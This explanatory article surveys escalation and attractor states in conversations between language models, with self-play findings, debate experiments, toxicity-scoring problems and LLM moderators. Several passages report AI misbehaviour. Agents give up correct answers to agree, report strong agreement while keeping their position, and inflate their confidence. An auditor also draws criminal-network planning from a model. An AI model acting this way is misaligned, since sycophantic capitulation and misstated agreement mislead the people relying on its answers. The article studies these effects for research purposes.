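# Damping escalation in conversations between language models

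## How intensity rises when language models answer each other

A language model is a program that reads a text and writes a continuation of it. Most people encounter one as a chatbot, where a person writes a message, the model replies, and the person decides what comes next. Developers also connect models to one another. One model may plan a task while another checks it, or several may debate a question before one reports an answer. Models connected this way can exchange many messages without a person writing anything.

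Conversations between language models sometimes become more intense as they go on. A polite debate may end in accusations, or two models that began with a greeting may end up praising each other in strings of symbols. Researchers and developers have proposed several restraints, including calmer instructions, extra participants who steer or object, rules for stopping, and changes to what each model remembers. Which of these should work depends on why the intensity rises, and the explanation starts with how the models exchange messages.

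A controlling program starts a transcript with some opening text and sends the transcript to one model, along with that model's instructions. The model writes a message, and the program adds it to the transcript and repeats the process with the next model. A model with a role and instructions in this loop is called an agent. A turn is one message from one participant, and a round is one turn from each participant. Researchers call the setup self-play when the participants are copies of a single model and mixed-play when they are different models.

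In the simplest setup, a model carries only the transcript from one turn to the next, so each turn starts from whatever tone has built up there. Because the transcript includes the model's own earlier messages, each model responds to itself as well as to its partner.

### Five forms of intensity

Intensity is how extreme a turn is on a stated scale. Escalation is a rise in intensity over successive turns, and damping is any intervention that slows, stops or reverses that rise. The scale has to be stated because "intensity" can refer to five different things. The examples below are invented.

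- Hostility is the aggression in the wording. An agent that wrote "I read the figures differently" writes, six turns later, "you are misleading everyone here".
- Stated confidence is how sure an agent claims to be. An agent puts its answer at 60 per cent likely and later at 95, although neither side has brought in a new fact. Experimenters have recorded rises of this sort in debates between models.
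- Extremity of opinion concerns the position itself. A proposal to charge drivers at rush hour becomes a proposal to ban private cars.
- Enthusiasm is the warmth and excitement of a turn. "Good idea" becomes "this will change everything".
- Severity of action concerns what agents do. Two agents that act for rival states in a crisis game go from a formal protest to a blockade, and from the blockade to a missile strike.

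Intensity can rise in one form without rising in the others. An agent can order a missile strike in polite language, or hold an extreme opinion while admitting doubts. A restraint that softens an agent's wording may therefore not change its decisions.

### A documented runaway

The best documented case involves escalating enthusiasm. Anthropic's May 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, the long technical document released with the models, describes how staff connected two copies of Opus 4 and let them talk without a task. In 90 to 100 per cent of the conversations, the copies soon turned to consciousness and the nature of their own existence. They moved on to lavish mutual thanks and then to spiritual or poetic language. By turn 30, most conversations were about cosmic unity or collective consciousness, commonly with Sanskrit words, emoji, or blank messages.

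Anthropic named this the "spiritual bliss" attractor state. An attractor state is a style or topic that a model's long conversations settle into from many different starting points. Anthropic had not intentionally trained the model towards it.

The company counted words and emoji in 200 of these 30-turn conversations. "Consciousness" appeared in every one, about 96 times on average, and "eternal" in all but one, about 54 times. The emoji counts show runaway escalation more clearly. A spiral emoji appeared in only 16.5 per cent of the transcripts, but the average across all 200 was 15 uses, or about 3,000 in total. A single conversation accounted for 2,725 of them.

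According to the same card, when Anthropic let the copies end the conversation, they did so after about seven turns. By then they had discussed consciousness and thanked each other profusely, but they had typically not reached the spiritual stage. Giving the model a task did not reliably prevent the drift. In automated safety tests where the model had a specific job or role, about 13 per cent of interactions reached the bliss state within 50 turns. One of these began with Opus 4 laying out a criminal network, with darknet nodes and a scheme for mixing cryptocurrency, while an auditor tried to draw out dangerous behaviour, and ended in short mystical verses about a gateless gate. Similar talk also occurred between the agents that ran a small shop in Anthropic's Project Vend.

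Conversations between newer Claude models end differently. For the April 2026 system card of Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic ran 200 self-play conversations of 30 turns for each of several models, varying the wording of an instruction to act freely. Claude Opus 4.1 reached the bliss ending in 32 per cent of its conversations, while models from the 4.5 generation onward did not reach it in any. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.6 instead dwindled to exchanges of single emoji, in 66 and 57 per cent of conversations. Mythos Preview stayed coherent more often, and 55 per cent of its conversations ended in a circular discussion of why the conversation would not end. In one, the two copies wrote a sonnet together, said goodbye, and kept sending messages after promising to stop.

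Consciousness was the main subject in 72 per cent of Claude Sonnet 4's conversations and in fewer than 5 per cent of those of Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview. Average emoji use per conversation fell from 1,306 for Opus 4.1 to 37 for Mythos Preview, and was 0.2 for Opus 4.5. By that crude measure, enthusiasm has dropped a great deal, but conversations still tend to settle into repetitive patterns, so escalation and attractor states need separate names. For example, a conversation that ends in alternating thumbs-up signs has reached an attractor state but is not escalating.

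Anthropic published a *System Card* for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 in June 2026 and another for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 in September 2026. Neither lists a section on self-play conversations in its contents.

Conversations between other companies' models end differently. Early in 2026, independent researchers ran a smaller version of the test, with five open-ended prompts, 30 turns and a plain instruction to be a helpful assistant. Copies of OpenAI's GPT-5.2 tended to draft procedures and revise them repeatedly. Given rock climbing as a subject, they moved on to how gyms grade their routes, and finished by sending each other the same two short phrases about local grades. When one copy of xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast played a bored office worker with a spreadsheet problem, the conversation escalated into an all-capitals celebration of video games, beer and fantasy football. OLMo,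 a family of openly released models, had no single typical ending. Five conversations per model are too few to give rates, but they show that bliss is one of many possible endings.

A model can correctly describe a feedback loop and still remain in it, as happened in a mixed-play conversation from the same experiments. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Grok invented a colour, wrote a covenant in its honour and performed a rite. Sonnet then correctly wrote that the two of them were iterating on their own outputs and amplifying the signal, and Grok agreed. The conversation still did not return to ordinary talk, and it wound down into a repeated row of symbols.

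### Proposed causes

The most basic proposed cause is that models imitate the context. A language model learns by predicting how texts continue, and texts usually continue as they began, so ten excited messages make an excited eleventh more likely. Ko and Geiping (2026), in *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations*, relate this to an experiment by Wang and colleagues in which repeated paraphrasing of a text settled into a stable alternation between two states. Wang and colleagues attributed the result to the self-reinforcing nature of next-word prediction. Imitation explains well why a tone persists, but it does not by itself explain why the tone gets stronger, since a perfect imitator would hold it steady.

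Sycophancy, the habit of agreeing with and flattering the other party, could supply the missing increase. Researchers generally trace it to the way companies train their assistants, which is partly on human ratings of answers. A human partner offers some resistance to the habit, but a second copy of the model shares it, so each copy can endorse the other's last reply and add a little.

*The Claude Bliss Attractor*, an essay by Scott Alexander on his blog Astral Codex Ten, gives the fullest version of this account. It draws an analogy with image generation. When people asked ChatGPT to reproduce a photograph, then to reproduce the copy, and so on for hundreds of steps, the pictures ended as grotesque racial caricatures. The essay attributes this to a bias too small to see in one picture, which accumulates when each output becomes the next input. On this view, Claude has a slight leaning towards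 spiritual talk, because training it to be warm, open-minded and curious brought along other traits that such characters have in human writing. The leaning is undetectable when Claude answers a question about flatworm genetics, but it emerges over hundreds of exchanges with nothing else to respond to.

In *Claude Finds God*, an interview with the magazine *Asterisk*, two Anthropic researchers who worked on the original experiments, Sam Bowman and Kyle Fish, partly agree with the essay. Bowman thinks its account is about right. In his view, models learn during training to take conversations in a warmer and more open-hearted direction, and if that builds on itself fifty times, the result is mantras and spiral emoji. Fish is not surprised that two copies go to some extreme, but he did not expect one extreme to dominate so completely. He tentatively suggests that many such leanings exist and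 this one is slightly stronger than the rest. Bowman also tried to steer conversations towards the dark, prophetic style of other AI-to-AI transcripts that circulated online, but got almost none of it. A strong built-in leaning explains that result better than a tendency to amplify whatever the model receives first.

The interviewer Clara Collier objected that if each copy exaggerates what the other has just written, the conversation should become steadily more manic. Instead, over long runs, the mania gives way to calm, then to near-empty messages with an occasional candle emoji. Bowman and Fish do not have an explanation. Fish adds that the earlier stages are puzzling too, because simple reinforcement of talk about consciousness should produce ever deeper philosophy, but the conversations change character several times. Amplification explains the rise in intensity much better than the later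 decline. One guess is that imitation contributes to the decline, since a short reply invites a shorter one.

Assigned opposing roles are an obvious possible cause of rising hostility or extremity. An agent instructed to oppose a proposal has a reason to disagree in every turn, whatever its partner concedes, and each attack gives the partner something new to rebut. But conversations also drift without opposing roles. The Opus 4 copies had none, and Ko and Geiping found that models still moved to endpoints of their own when both were assigned the neutral role of discussant. Roles probably affect which form of intensity rises more than whether the conversation drifts at all.

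The last proposed cause is the lack of outside input. In ordinary use, a person changes the subject, gets bored, or reports that the code still crashes. Two models alone get no such input. Anthropic observed that some self-play conversations opened with a small task the models had invented, and that this structure faded within a few turns. The 13 per cent figure from the safety tests supports this explanation, since models with a job to do reached the bliss state much less often than models without one. But those tests also differed from the free conversations in partner, prompt and length, so the comparison is weak evidence at best.

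Anthropic isolated this cause better in an experiment where a user sent Mythos Preview the single word "hi" again and again. The model commented on the pattern for roughly seven turns. It then began some form of entertainment, often a serial story, and built it up over 50 to 100 turns, with climaxes at round numbers. One story sent eleven animals on a quest against a villain called Lord Bye-ron, the Ungreeter. Eventually the replies shrank to an emoji or two, or a "hi". The user's messages contained no excitement for the model to reflect, so the build-up must have come from the model's own tendencies and earlier turns. Escalation can therefore happen without an agreeable partner, though one may speed it up.

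### A simple model of gain

A one-line formula helps to keep these causes apart:

next intensity = gain × current intensity + push

Gain is how much of one turn's intensity carries over to the next. Push is the intensity each turn adds regardless of what came before, for example because a model was instructed to attack the other side. Imitation and agreeableness would mainly affect the gain, while opposing roles would mainly affect the push. The formula is illustrative, and its numbers are chosen for convenience, not based on data.

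If there is no push, each turn multiplies intensity by the gain, so after *n* turns the starting value has grown or shrunk by a factor of the gain to the power *n*.

| Starting intensity | Gain | After 10 turns | After 30 turns |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.1 | about 2.6 | about 17 |
| 1 | 0.9 | about 0.35 | about 0.04 |
| 0.5 | 1.1 | about 1.3 | about 8.7 |

A gain of 1.1 and a gain of 0.9 would be hard to tell apart in any single reply, but after ten turns the resulting intensities differ by a factor of more than seven. This is why a bias too small to notice in one answer can dominate a long conversation.

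The bottom row matters most for restraining a conversation. If the starting intensity is halved but the gain stays at 1.1, intensity still grows, and by turn ten it exceeds the undamped conversation's starting level. Intensity doubles about every seven turns at that gain, so halving the starting intensity only delays escalation by about seven turns.

With a gain below 1 and a constant push, intensity approaches a fixed level equal to the push divided by (1 − gain). At a gain of 0.9 and a push of 0.2, that level is 2. A conversation that starts at 1 will climb to about 1.65 after ten turns, then flatten out as it approaches 2. Researchers who see only those ten turns could easily mistake the climb for runaway escalation.

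The formula has no upper limit, but real scales do. An agent cannot be more than 100 per cent confident, for example. Its constant gain also cannot account for a conversation that rises into mania and then falls into silence, as happened with Opus 4. And the formula uses only the latest turn, whereas an agent normally reads the whole transcript.

### Where a restraint can act

The loop offers five places to intervene: the instructions, the message, the speaker order, the memory and the length.

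Instructions are the easiest thing to change. Removing an order to win at all costs lowers the push, and asking agents to answer more mildly than the message they received is meant to lower the gain. However, the instruction stays the same length while the transcript grows, so its influence may weaken. In the independent experiments described above, the researchers told GPT-5.2 to avoid its habitual frameworks, protocols, numbered versions and decision trees. The conversation began naturally, with talk about being busy but not satisfied, but by turn 22 the copies had built a branching decision procedure. Adding a concrete subject, climbing, to the same prohibitions seems to have helped. The copies kept talking about climbing in three runs, though the conversation became extremely technical.

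The controlling program can intervene after one agent writes a message and before the next agent reads it. It can hold the message back, have another model rewrite it, or reject it unless it contains evidence. All three methods aim to reduce the gain, which is how much intensity passes from one turn to the next.

Speaker order matters because the speakers' gains multiply over a round. Two debaters, each with a gain of 1.1, together raise intensity by a factor of 1.21 per round. If a third agent with a gain of 0.7 speaks after them, the factor falls to about 0.85 and the conversation cools. If the third agent's gain is 0.9, the factor is about 1.09, so intensity still rises even though that agent is calmer than either debater.

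That calculation overstates the third agent's calming effect, because the heated messages remain in the transcript and the debaters will read them again on their next turns. This explains the interest in managing the agents' memory. The program can shorten the transcript, replace old turns with a neutral summary, or show an agent only part of what the others wrote.

Length is the bluntest of the five factors. At a gain of 1.1 per turn, a conversation nearly doubles in intensity after seven turns and grows about seventeenfold after thirty. The Opus 4 copies that could end their conversations did so at about the seventh turn and mostly did not reach the spiritual stage, though until then they had followed the same path as the copies that could not leave.

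## Measuring escalation, and telling restraint from a change of tone

To test whether a restraint works, an experimenter must score every turn. Hostility, confidence, opinion, enthusiasm and action need different scores, and each of the usual scores can fall even when what it is meant to measure hasn't changed.

### Scoring the five forms

The standard tool for measuring hostility has been Perspective API, a free service from Google's subsidiary Jigsaw that gives a short text a toxicity score between 0 and 1. Jigsaw defines a toxic comment as a rude, disrespectful or unreasonable one that is likely to make people leave a discussion. Tsirmpas, Androutsopoulos and Pavlopoulos (2025), in *Designing Synthetic Discussion Generation Systems*, used Perspective API to score the comments in simulated online discussions between models.

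In *Bye Bye Perspective API*, Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026) reviewed 241 papers that used or examined Perspective API, and described several faults that matter for conversations between models. The service rates each text in isolation, so "I would expect nothing less from you" gets the same score after a compliment as after an insult. It also reads only the first 501 characters (roughly 80 words), a limit missing from the published documentation. Replies in model debates often run to 100 or 200 words, and one that opens with thanks and closes with an accusation could score as polite. Because the scale is not calibrated, a rise from 0.2 to 0.4 does not mean that hostility has doubled.

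The scores are especially poor at detecting subtler hostility. When other researchers compared them with human judgements of incivility in tweets from members of the US Congress, the best F1 at any cut-off was 0.33. F1 combines the share of uncivil tweets that a tool catches with the share of the tweets it flags that are uncivil, and a perfect tool scores 1. Models trained to be polite are probably more likely to condescend than to swear, so this weakness may matter more when scoring their text than when scoring people's.

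Jigsaw also retrained the underlying model without publishing version numbers. When researchers rescored a standard set of test prompts with a later version, the number labelled toxic fell by 49 per cent. An experimenter who scored unrestrained conversations before such a change and restrained ones after it could have recorded a large damping effect caused entirely by the retraining.

Perspective API will remain active only until 31 December 2026, according to its *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*. The replacements share some of its faults. Detoxify, the most widely used open alternative, was trained on competition data from Jigsaw, which developed Perspective. OpenAI can change the model behind its moderation service without changing the name. With guard models such as Llama Guard, the experimenter writes the definition of toxicity into a prompt, so two studies can use the same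 tool and measure different things. For new work, Hartmann and colleagues recommend human labels where possible, or calibrated classifiers with openly released weights.

Stated confidence is easier to score, because the experimenter can ask for it. *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win* (Prasad and Nguyen, 2025) staged 60 three-round debates between ten models on six policy motions. After each speech, a model privately bet from 0 to 100 on its own victory and explained the bet. The average bet rose from 72.9 at the opening to 83.3 at the close. Two opponents' chances of winning cannot add up to more than 100, so the bets can show overconfidence without anyone judging who won. In 61.7 per cent of the debates, both sides claimed a chance above 75.

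However, a private bet is still generated text and may not match the model's other statements. In debates between copies of one model, the bet disagreed with the estimate in the private explanation in 17.6 per cent of the cases where the explanation contained one. A bet on winning also differs from confidence in a claim, since an agent can expect to win with an argument it considers weak.

Experimenters can measure escalation in actions by assigning points to each one. The wargame study *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) sorted 27 possible moves into six classes, from de-escalation at −2 points to nuclear use at 60, and averaged each turn's points over eight nations. The main advantage of such a score is that polite wording cannot lower it. But the weights are a matter of judgement, and averaging can hide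 the event that matters most. One nation's nuclear strike adds 7.5 points to the average, slightly less than the 8 points added when all eight nations make two posturing moves each.

One way to score opinions is by their spread, meaning how far apart the agents' answers lie. The experimenter also has to report the average position, because a shrinking spread can look like moderation when the group has become more extreme. If three agents start at 4, 5 and 6 on a seven-point scale and all end at 7, the distance between the outermost two falls from 2 to 0, but the whole group has moved to the end of the scale. Some survey questions have answers in no particular order, such as a choice among religions, and for these the experimenter can only count who agrees with whom.

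Enthusiasm has the crudest scores. A single transcript can dominate word and emoji counts like Anthropic's, and such counts miss excitement in ordinary words.

Another model can act as a judge and rate each turn. In principle a judge can score any of the five forms, including sarcasm, but its reliability depends on the question. Qian (2026), in *What Does Multi-Agent Debate Actually Change?*, asked a judge how far a reply agreed with the message it answered. On a sample of 50 replies, a second judge from another company gave the same rating for 44 and a human checker for 43. Prasad and Nguyen asked a panel of models the harder question of who had won a debate. The models disagreed with one another, and identical debates sometimes received different verdicts. Prasad and Nguyen concluded that they could not say who had won without extensive judging by human experts.

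### Comparison groups and turn-by-turn scores

Agents change their answers even when nothing has influenced them. In *Not All Flips Are Conformity* (Hao, Wu and colleagues, 2026), five copies of GPT-4o answered multiple-choice exam questions. Where the copies disagreed, each one answered again under three separate conditions: alone, after seeing the others' answers, and after seeing their answers and reasoning. The copies changed 46.9 per cent of their answers after seeing the others' answers, but they also changed 37.0 per cent when reconsidering alone, so the first figure overstates the effect of social influence. Of the answers that changed after a copy saw the others' answers, 55 per cent also changed when it reconsidered alone.

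The rate of solitary change ranged from 11.9 per cent for DeepSeek-V4-Flash to 74.1 per cent for Qwen3-Plus. It also depended on wording. In a separate check, explicitly asking models to reconsider changed 16.7 per cent of answers, while a neutral request to answer again changed 8.8 per cent. These experiments tracked answers rather than intensity, but any test of a restraint faces the same problem. The untreated conversations need the same models, prompts, topics and length as the treated ones, so a baseline from someone else's experiment is not enough.

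None of the four main set-ups that Prasad and Nguyen ran had models place confidence bets three times without an opponent. Some of the rise in confidence may therefore come from repeated asking, or from a model rereading its own speeches. A restraint aimed at the opponent's messages would not reduce that part of the rise.

A restraint that adds text needs an extra control. A moderator's message lengthens the transcript and separates the debaters' turns, so the interruption itself might reduce escalation, whatever the moderator says. In one test, Qian replaced an agent's argument with a neutral sentence about the moderator noting the time, repeated until it was about as long as the argument. Trials of moderators could include a similar placebo.

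The experimenter also needs scores from every turn, because a restraint can lower intensity throughout a conversation (a level effect), change how intensity develops from one turn to the next (a slope effect), or do both. In the gain formula, a lower starting intensity is a level effect and a lower gain is a slope effect. An average over the whole conversation or a score from only the last turn mixes the two effects.

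The average bets from Prasad and Nguyen show why this matters:

| Debaters | Opening | Rebuttal | Closing | Total rise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Different models | 72.9 | 77.7 | 83.3 | 10.3 |
| Copies of one model | 64.1 | 69.1 | 75.2 | 11.1 |
| Copies told their chance was exactly 50 per cent | 50.0 | 55.8 | 57.1 | 7.1 |

Telling the copies their true odds lowered their closing bets by 18 points, but 14 of those points were already there at the opening, before either side had seen the other's case. The closing bets alone therefore overstate how much the information restrained escalation. At the rebuttal, confidence rose by 5.8 points with the information and 5.0 without it. Only at the closing speech was the rise smaller with the information, at 1.3 points compared with 6.1. The information thus made the copies much less confident from the start and may have slowed the rise in confidence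 late in the debate, but three bets are too few to tell whether confidence had stopped rising.

Statistical models can separate the two effects. For example, Tsirmpas and colleagues estimated a moderator's effect on toxicity midway through a discussion separately from its effect on the change in toxicity per turn, with unmoderated discussions as the baseline. A straight-line slope would still badly misdescribe a conversation that rises and then falls, as those of Opus 4 did.

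### Tone and position

Even a good turn-by-turn score of what agents say doesn't show whether they have changed their minds. Qian tested this directly on 50 opinion questions from a collection of international surveys, such as whether a university education is more important for a boy than for a girl. Committees of two or three members debated each question. Some consisted of copies of GPT-5.6 Terra, some of three models from the GPT-5.6 family, and some of Terra, Alibaba's Qwen3.8-27B and Thinking Machines' Inkling.

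Each member first answered alone, choosing one of the survey's options and writing a paragraph in support. Debates between two members then ran for four turns, and debates among three ran for five. In each turn, the member received one of three instructions. The friendly instruction was to look for common ground and concede good points. The hostile one was to stress-test every position and agree only if convinced. The neutral one added nothing about tone. Qian fixed the schedule of tones in advance, so the instruction did not depend on how the debate was going.

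The member returned a reply, its current option and reasons, and a label for how far it agreed with the message it was answering. Only the reply went to the other members. Qian then analysed the same debates in five layers: the label, the agreement shown in the reply, changes of position at each turn, the strength of the position, and the difference between first and last positions.

Tone had a very large effect on the label. The table gives the percentage of replies whose author reported strong agreement:

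| Committee | Friendly | Neutral | Hostile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two members, same model | 92.3 | 87.3 | 16.7 |
| Two members, same family | 81.0 | 69.7 | 19.3 |
| Two members, mixed families | 70.7 | 66.7 | 9.7 |
| Three members, same model | 96.3 | 92.4 | 14.0 |
| Three members, same family | 83.6 | 76.3 | 15.2 |
| Three members, mixed families | 70.7 | 64.7 | 9.5 |

The hostile instruction rarely produced outright opposition. Members reported strong disagreement in only 9 of 7,797 replies. In two-member debates between copies of one model, most hostile replies still leaned towards agreement, while in mixed pairs 43.7 per cent leaned towards disagreement.

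For the second layer, a judge rated a sample of the replies without seeing the members' labels or the tone instructions. Its rating matched the member's in 81.8 to 92.2 per cent of cases, depending on the committee, so the labels broadly described what the members had written. The main discrepancy was that the judge rated about a fifth to a quarter of the replies labelled "leaning agree" as strong agreement.

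Positions were far more stable than labels. In the third layer, which covered two-member debates, members switched options in only 4.1 to 5.2 per cent of turns, and the switches clustered where a member conceded. When a peer had leaned towards disagreement and the member then reported strong agreement with that objection, the member switched every time in same-model and same-family pairs and 55 per cent of the time in mixed pairs. Each of these figures is based on 16 to 20 cases. When the member kept disagreeing, it switched in at most 3.1 per cent of cases.

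In one of the concessions, Terra changed its reading of the question more than its moral view. Asked about homosexuality, it had first chosen "not a moral issue". Inkling objected that people ordinarily take the question to be about real relationships and would hear that answer as evasive. Terra agreed and switched to "morally acceptable".

The fourth layer examined whether an agent weakened in its position without abandoning it. Qian read the probabilities that Qwen and Inkling assigned to each option as their next answer, which is possible with openly released models. Across later turns, the probability of the option each model already held rose slightly, from 92.1 to 95.5 per cent for Qwen and from 96.3 to 96.9 per cent for Inkling. Qwen's probability for the option it went on to choose had risen much more earlier, from 45.9 per cent before its own answer was in the transcript to 93.0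 per cent afterwards. Having stated an answer affected the probability much more than the other member's arguments did.

At least one model's support for the reasons was less firm. Qian asked each model to rate its own earlier paragraph after reading either a peer's argument or the filler about the moderator. After an objection, Qwen's most likely rating dropped from "completely agree" to "mostly agree" in 46 of 55 comparisons, while Inkling's usually stayed at "completely agree". These ratings describe a model's next answer in a particular context, so they cannot show that it holds a lasting belief.

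The fifth layer compared each member's first option with the one it held at its last turn. The two were identical in 92.2 to 96.6 per cent of comparisons, and three-member debates produced no more change than two-member ones. In a follow-up experiment, ordering members to oppose each other hardly altered how often they kept their first option.

A change in tone is therefore no evidence that positions have moderated or hardened. The agreement labels moved by 60 to 80 percentage points while the underlying options barely changed, so an experimenter who recorded only the labels would have concluded that the friendly instruction was a great success.

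The study has limits that bear on this conclusion. Tones varied from turn to turn within a debate, and Qian did not break down the final positions by tone, so a small effect could have gone unnoticed. Members also agreed with most messages even under neutral instructions, and agents that already agree have little to revise. Survey options are a coarse measure, because an agent can become much more vehement while still choosing "disapprove". The hostile instruction was to give tough criticism rather than insults, and debates lasted at most five turns. It is still unknown whether thirty turns of real abuse would harden positions.

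### What hostility costs

Although tone is a poor guide to positions, one reason to restrain it is that uncivil debates take longer. In *The High Cost of Incivility*, Mangold (2025) set pairs of agents to argue opposite sides of randomly chosen topics, each trying to convince the other. In some debates, one agent had instructions to be toxic while its opponent remained constructive. A debate ended when an agent wrote "convinced" or when a third model, consulted after each exchange, judged that the two agreed.

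| Toxic agent's behaviour | Debates | Average arguments before the end | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 162 | 9.40 | – |
| Mild: sarcastic, smug, passive-aggressive | 158 | 11.30 | 20% |
| Moderate: condescending, belittling, rude | 160 | 11.75 | 25% |

Both increases were statistically significant. Mangold observed that the constructive agent spent turns restating its case, clearing up misunderstandings and calming things down. The amount of computing needed could grow faster than the number of arguments. If each agent rereads the whole transcript before it speaks and the arguments are equally long, 25 per cent more arguments means well over 50 per cent more text to read.

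The experiment measured the effect of assigned hostility. It did not measure whether hostility escalated or how good the outcome was, and some of the additional arguments may have been useful. Mangold also planned a "heavy" level with open insults and contempt, but the models refused so often that too few valid debates remained to analyse. Refusals can also distort tests of restraints. If the most heated conversations are the most likely to break off, those that remain will look calmer than the full set would have.

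### False success through empty agreement

Another drawback of using length to measure success is that a debate ends fastest when one side gives in. Two agents that drop their disagreement at once will score well on almost every measure described so far, with low toxicity, no spread of opinion and a short conversation. But if one of them was right at the start and gave way, the restraint has done harm.

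Yao, Shang and colleagues (2025), in *Peacemaker or Troublemaker*, studied this failure on questions with known answers. They sorted group states into four kinds: everyone agrees on the right answer, everyone agrees on a wrong one, the agents disagree and at least one is right, or they disagree and all are wrong. Their "disagreement collapse rate" is the share of debates starting in the third state that do not end with everyone agreeing on the right answer.

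When two copies of Llama 3.3 70B debated common-sense questions without a judge, the collapse rate was 86.4 per cent. Their overall accuracy was 83.7 per cent, compared with 85.0 for one copy answering alone. With three copies, the collapse rate fell to 49.4 per cent. The name is slightly misleading, because a debate that ends with the agents still disagreeing also counts as a collapse. A high rate is therefore not enough by itself to establish that agents gave in, so Yao and colleagues also tracked how often an agent abandoned a correct answer during a disagreement.

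They then varied agreeableness with eight instructions, ranging from a "troublemaker" who reasons independently to a "peacemaker" who puts harmony above accuracy. In debates without a judge, groups of only highly agreeable agents performed worst, and mixtures of the two types did best. This complicates the design of restraints, because telling agents to seek harmony is also an obvious way to lower hostility.

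Opinion questions have no right answer to check against, but a private record of positions can still reveal when a model expresses agreement without changing its position. In 20 sampled turns from the mixed pairs that Qian studied, a member reported strong agreement with an objection to its own view. In 9 of those turns, it kept the same option. Some of those members may have judged the objection compatible with their answer, but the transcript alone would not have shown that their positions were unchanged.

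Where the right answers are known, the remedy is to count helpful and harmful changes separately. Hao and colleagues identified 960 cases in which a copy of GPT-4o kept its answer when reconsidering alone but adopted another copy's answer after seeing it. The change corrected an error in 349 cases, introduced one in 295, and replaced one wrong answer with another in 316. Across the whole test, a majority vote was right 77.35 per cent of the time both after full debate and after each copy had reconsidered alone, but the debate used 57 per cent more tokens, the units of text that models process. The researchers also tried discouraging copying regardless of which answer was right. This suppressed both helpful and harmful changes and did not detectably improve accuracy.

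## Adding a moderator to the conversation

Online forums and public meetings often have someone who keeps the discussion in order without joining the argument, and developers can give a language model the same job. Here, a moderator is an extra agent that speaks in order to guide the others. Researchers on human discussion often call this role facilitation. *Evaluation and Facilitation of Online Discussions in the LLM Era* (Korre, Tsirmpas et al., 2025), a survey of the field, uses "facilitation" for taking an active part in a discussion to improve it, and "content moderation" for flagging or removing messages. The agents below mostly facilitate, whatever their designers call them.

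In the formula for gain, adding a calm moderator as a third speaker reduces how much intensity grows over a round, as long as the other agents respond to what it writes. Whether they respond depends partly on how the controlling program connects the moderator to the conversation.

### What the moderator sees and says

Tsirmpas and colleagues built a simulated forum with a typical moderator setup. After each participant's comment, the program sends the moderator its instructions and the last three comments. The moderator then writes a message or returns an empty string to stay silent. The program adds any message to the discussion, and the next participant reads it like any other comment. The moderator cannot delete or rewrite anything. Its instructions allow it to issue warnings and ban participants, but the published procedure has no step that removes anyone, so the moderator cannot enforce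 a ban.

The experiment compared three sets of instructions:

- The MIT prompt summarises training material for human facilitators from the MIT Center for Constructive Communication. It asks the moderator to create a warm atmosphere, draw in quiet participants and interrupt personal slights, but not to make decisions or check facts. The summary even kept a duty to manage breaks for stretching.
- The Cornell prompt summarises a manual for moderators of Regulation Room, a Cornell University website where the public discussed proposed US government rules. It asks for plain language, no more than two questions at a time, and requests for evidence or personal experience. The moderator should also redirect comments that are off topic and step in when people become offensive.
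- The minimal prompt contains only general rules, which the other two also include. The most important is to respond only if absolutely necessary and otherwise remain silent.

Human moderators usually follow what Korre and colleagues call an escalation ladder, starting with gentle reminders, moving to warnings, and disciplining people only as a last resort. Under the three-comment limit, a moderator sees at most one of its own comments, so it can't tell that it has already given the same warning five times.

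The limit also changes what the participants see. Without a moderator, a participant about to write sees the last three comments by participants. If a moderator speaks after every comment, and its messages count towards the three, the participant sees two moderator messages and only one participant's comment. A moderator that only announced the time would displace just as many comments, so some of the damping in this experiment could come from participants seeing fewer earlier comments. A placebo moderator of the kind described in the previous section would help to separate this effect from the effect of what the moderator says.

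Ordinary participants also read in their instructions that a moderator was present and could ban them, and that they should avoid obvious grounds for a ban if they wanted to stay. The trolls' instructions omit this warning. The paper prints only one version of the ordinary instructions, so it is unclear whether the unmoderated groups received the warning too. If they did, it cannot explain any difference between the groups, but if they did not, it may account for some of the apparent effect of moderation.

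### Toxicity with and without a moderator

Each discussion opened with an excerpt from a heated human discussion on Reddit. Seven simulated participants, with different ages, jobs and politics, then wrote a total of 15 comments. Some were trolls, told to annoy and provoke the others while passing as normal users. Tsirmpas and colleagues ran 30 discussions for each combination of six openly released models and four conditions (the three prompts and no moderator), for a total of 720 discussions.

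Perspective API scored the participants' comments for toxicity. The main analysis excludes the moderator's messages, which were milder, so the moderator could not improve the result just by adding polite text.

At the midpoint of an unmoderated discussion, the expected toxicity of a comment was 0.184. A moderator with the MIT prompt lowered this by 0.040 (22 per cent), one with the Cornell prompt by 0.032 (17 per cent) and one with the minimal prompt by 0.030 (16 per cent). Without a moderator, toxicity rose by 0.001 per turn. The MIT prompt reduced this rate by 0.002 and the minimal prompt by 0.001, while the Cornell prompt had no statistically significant effect on it.

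With the MIT prompt, toxicity changed by 0.001 − 0.002 = −0.001 per turn, so it fell slightly instead of rising. The table shows what the coefficients imply for ten turns around the midpoint. It uses the same slope for the Cornell prompt as for no moderator.

| Moderator | Five turns before midpoint | Midpoint | Five turns after midpoint | Change over ten turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.179 | 0.184 | 0.189 | +0.010 |
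| Minimal prompt | 0.154 | 0.154 | 0.154 | 0 |
| Cornell prompt | 0.147 | 0.152 | 0.157 | +0.010 |
| MIT prompt | 0.149 | 0.144 | 0.139 | −0.010 |

Over these ten turns, the difference between the MIT prompt and no moderator grows from 0.030 to 0.050, so most of the benefit is present at the start. The paper rounds its coefficients to three decimal places, so the true slope under the MIT prompt could be anything from flat to a fall of 0.002 per turn.

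The same lines, extended back to the first of the 15 comments, give a difference of about 0.026 before the moderator has spoken. Toxicity may have dropped abruptly after the first interventions, which a straight line cannot show, or something else, such as the threat of a ban, may have affected it from the beginning. This calculation counts only participants' comments as turns. If the regression also counted the moderator's messages, the initial difference would be nearer 0.01, and ten turns would contain only about five comments from participants.

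These are small effects on mild discussions, and they cannot be read as percentages of hostility because Perspective's scale is uncalibrated. There was also little escalation for a moderator to reduce. Of the six models, only the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 clearly became more toxic during a discussion. The slopes average over all six models, so they are weak evidence of how well a moderator would handle runaway escalation.

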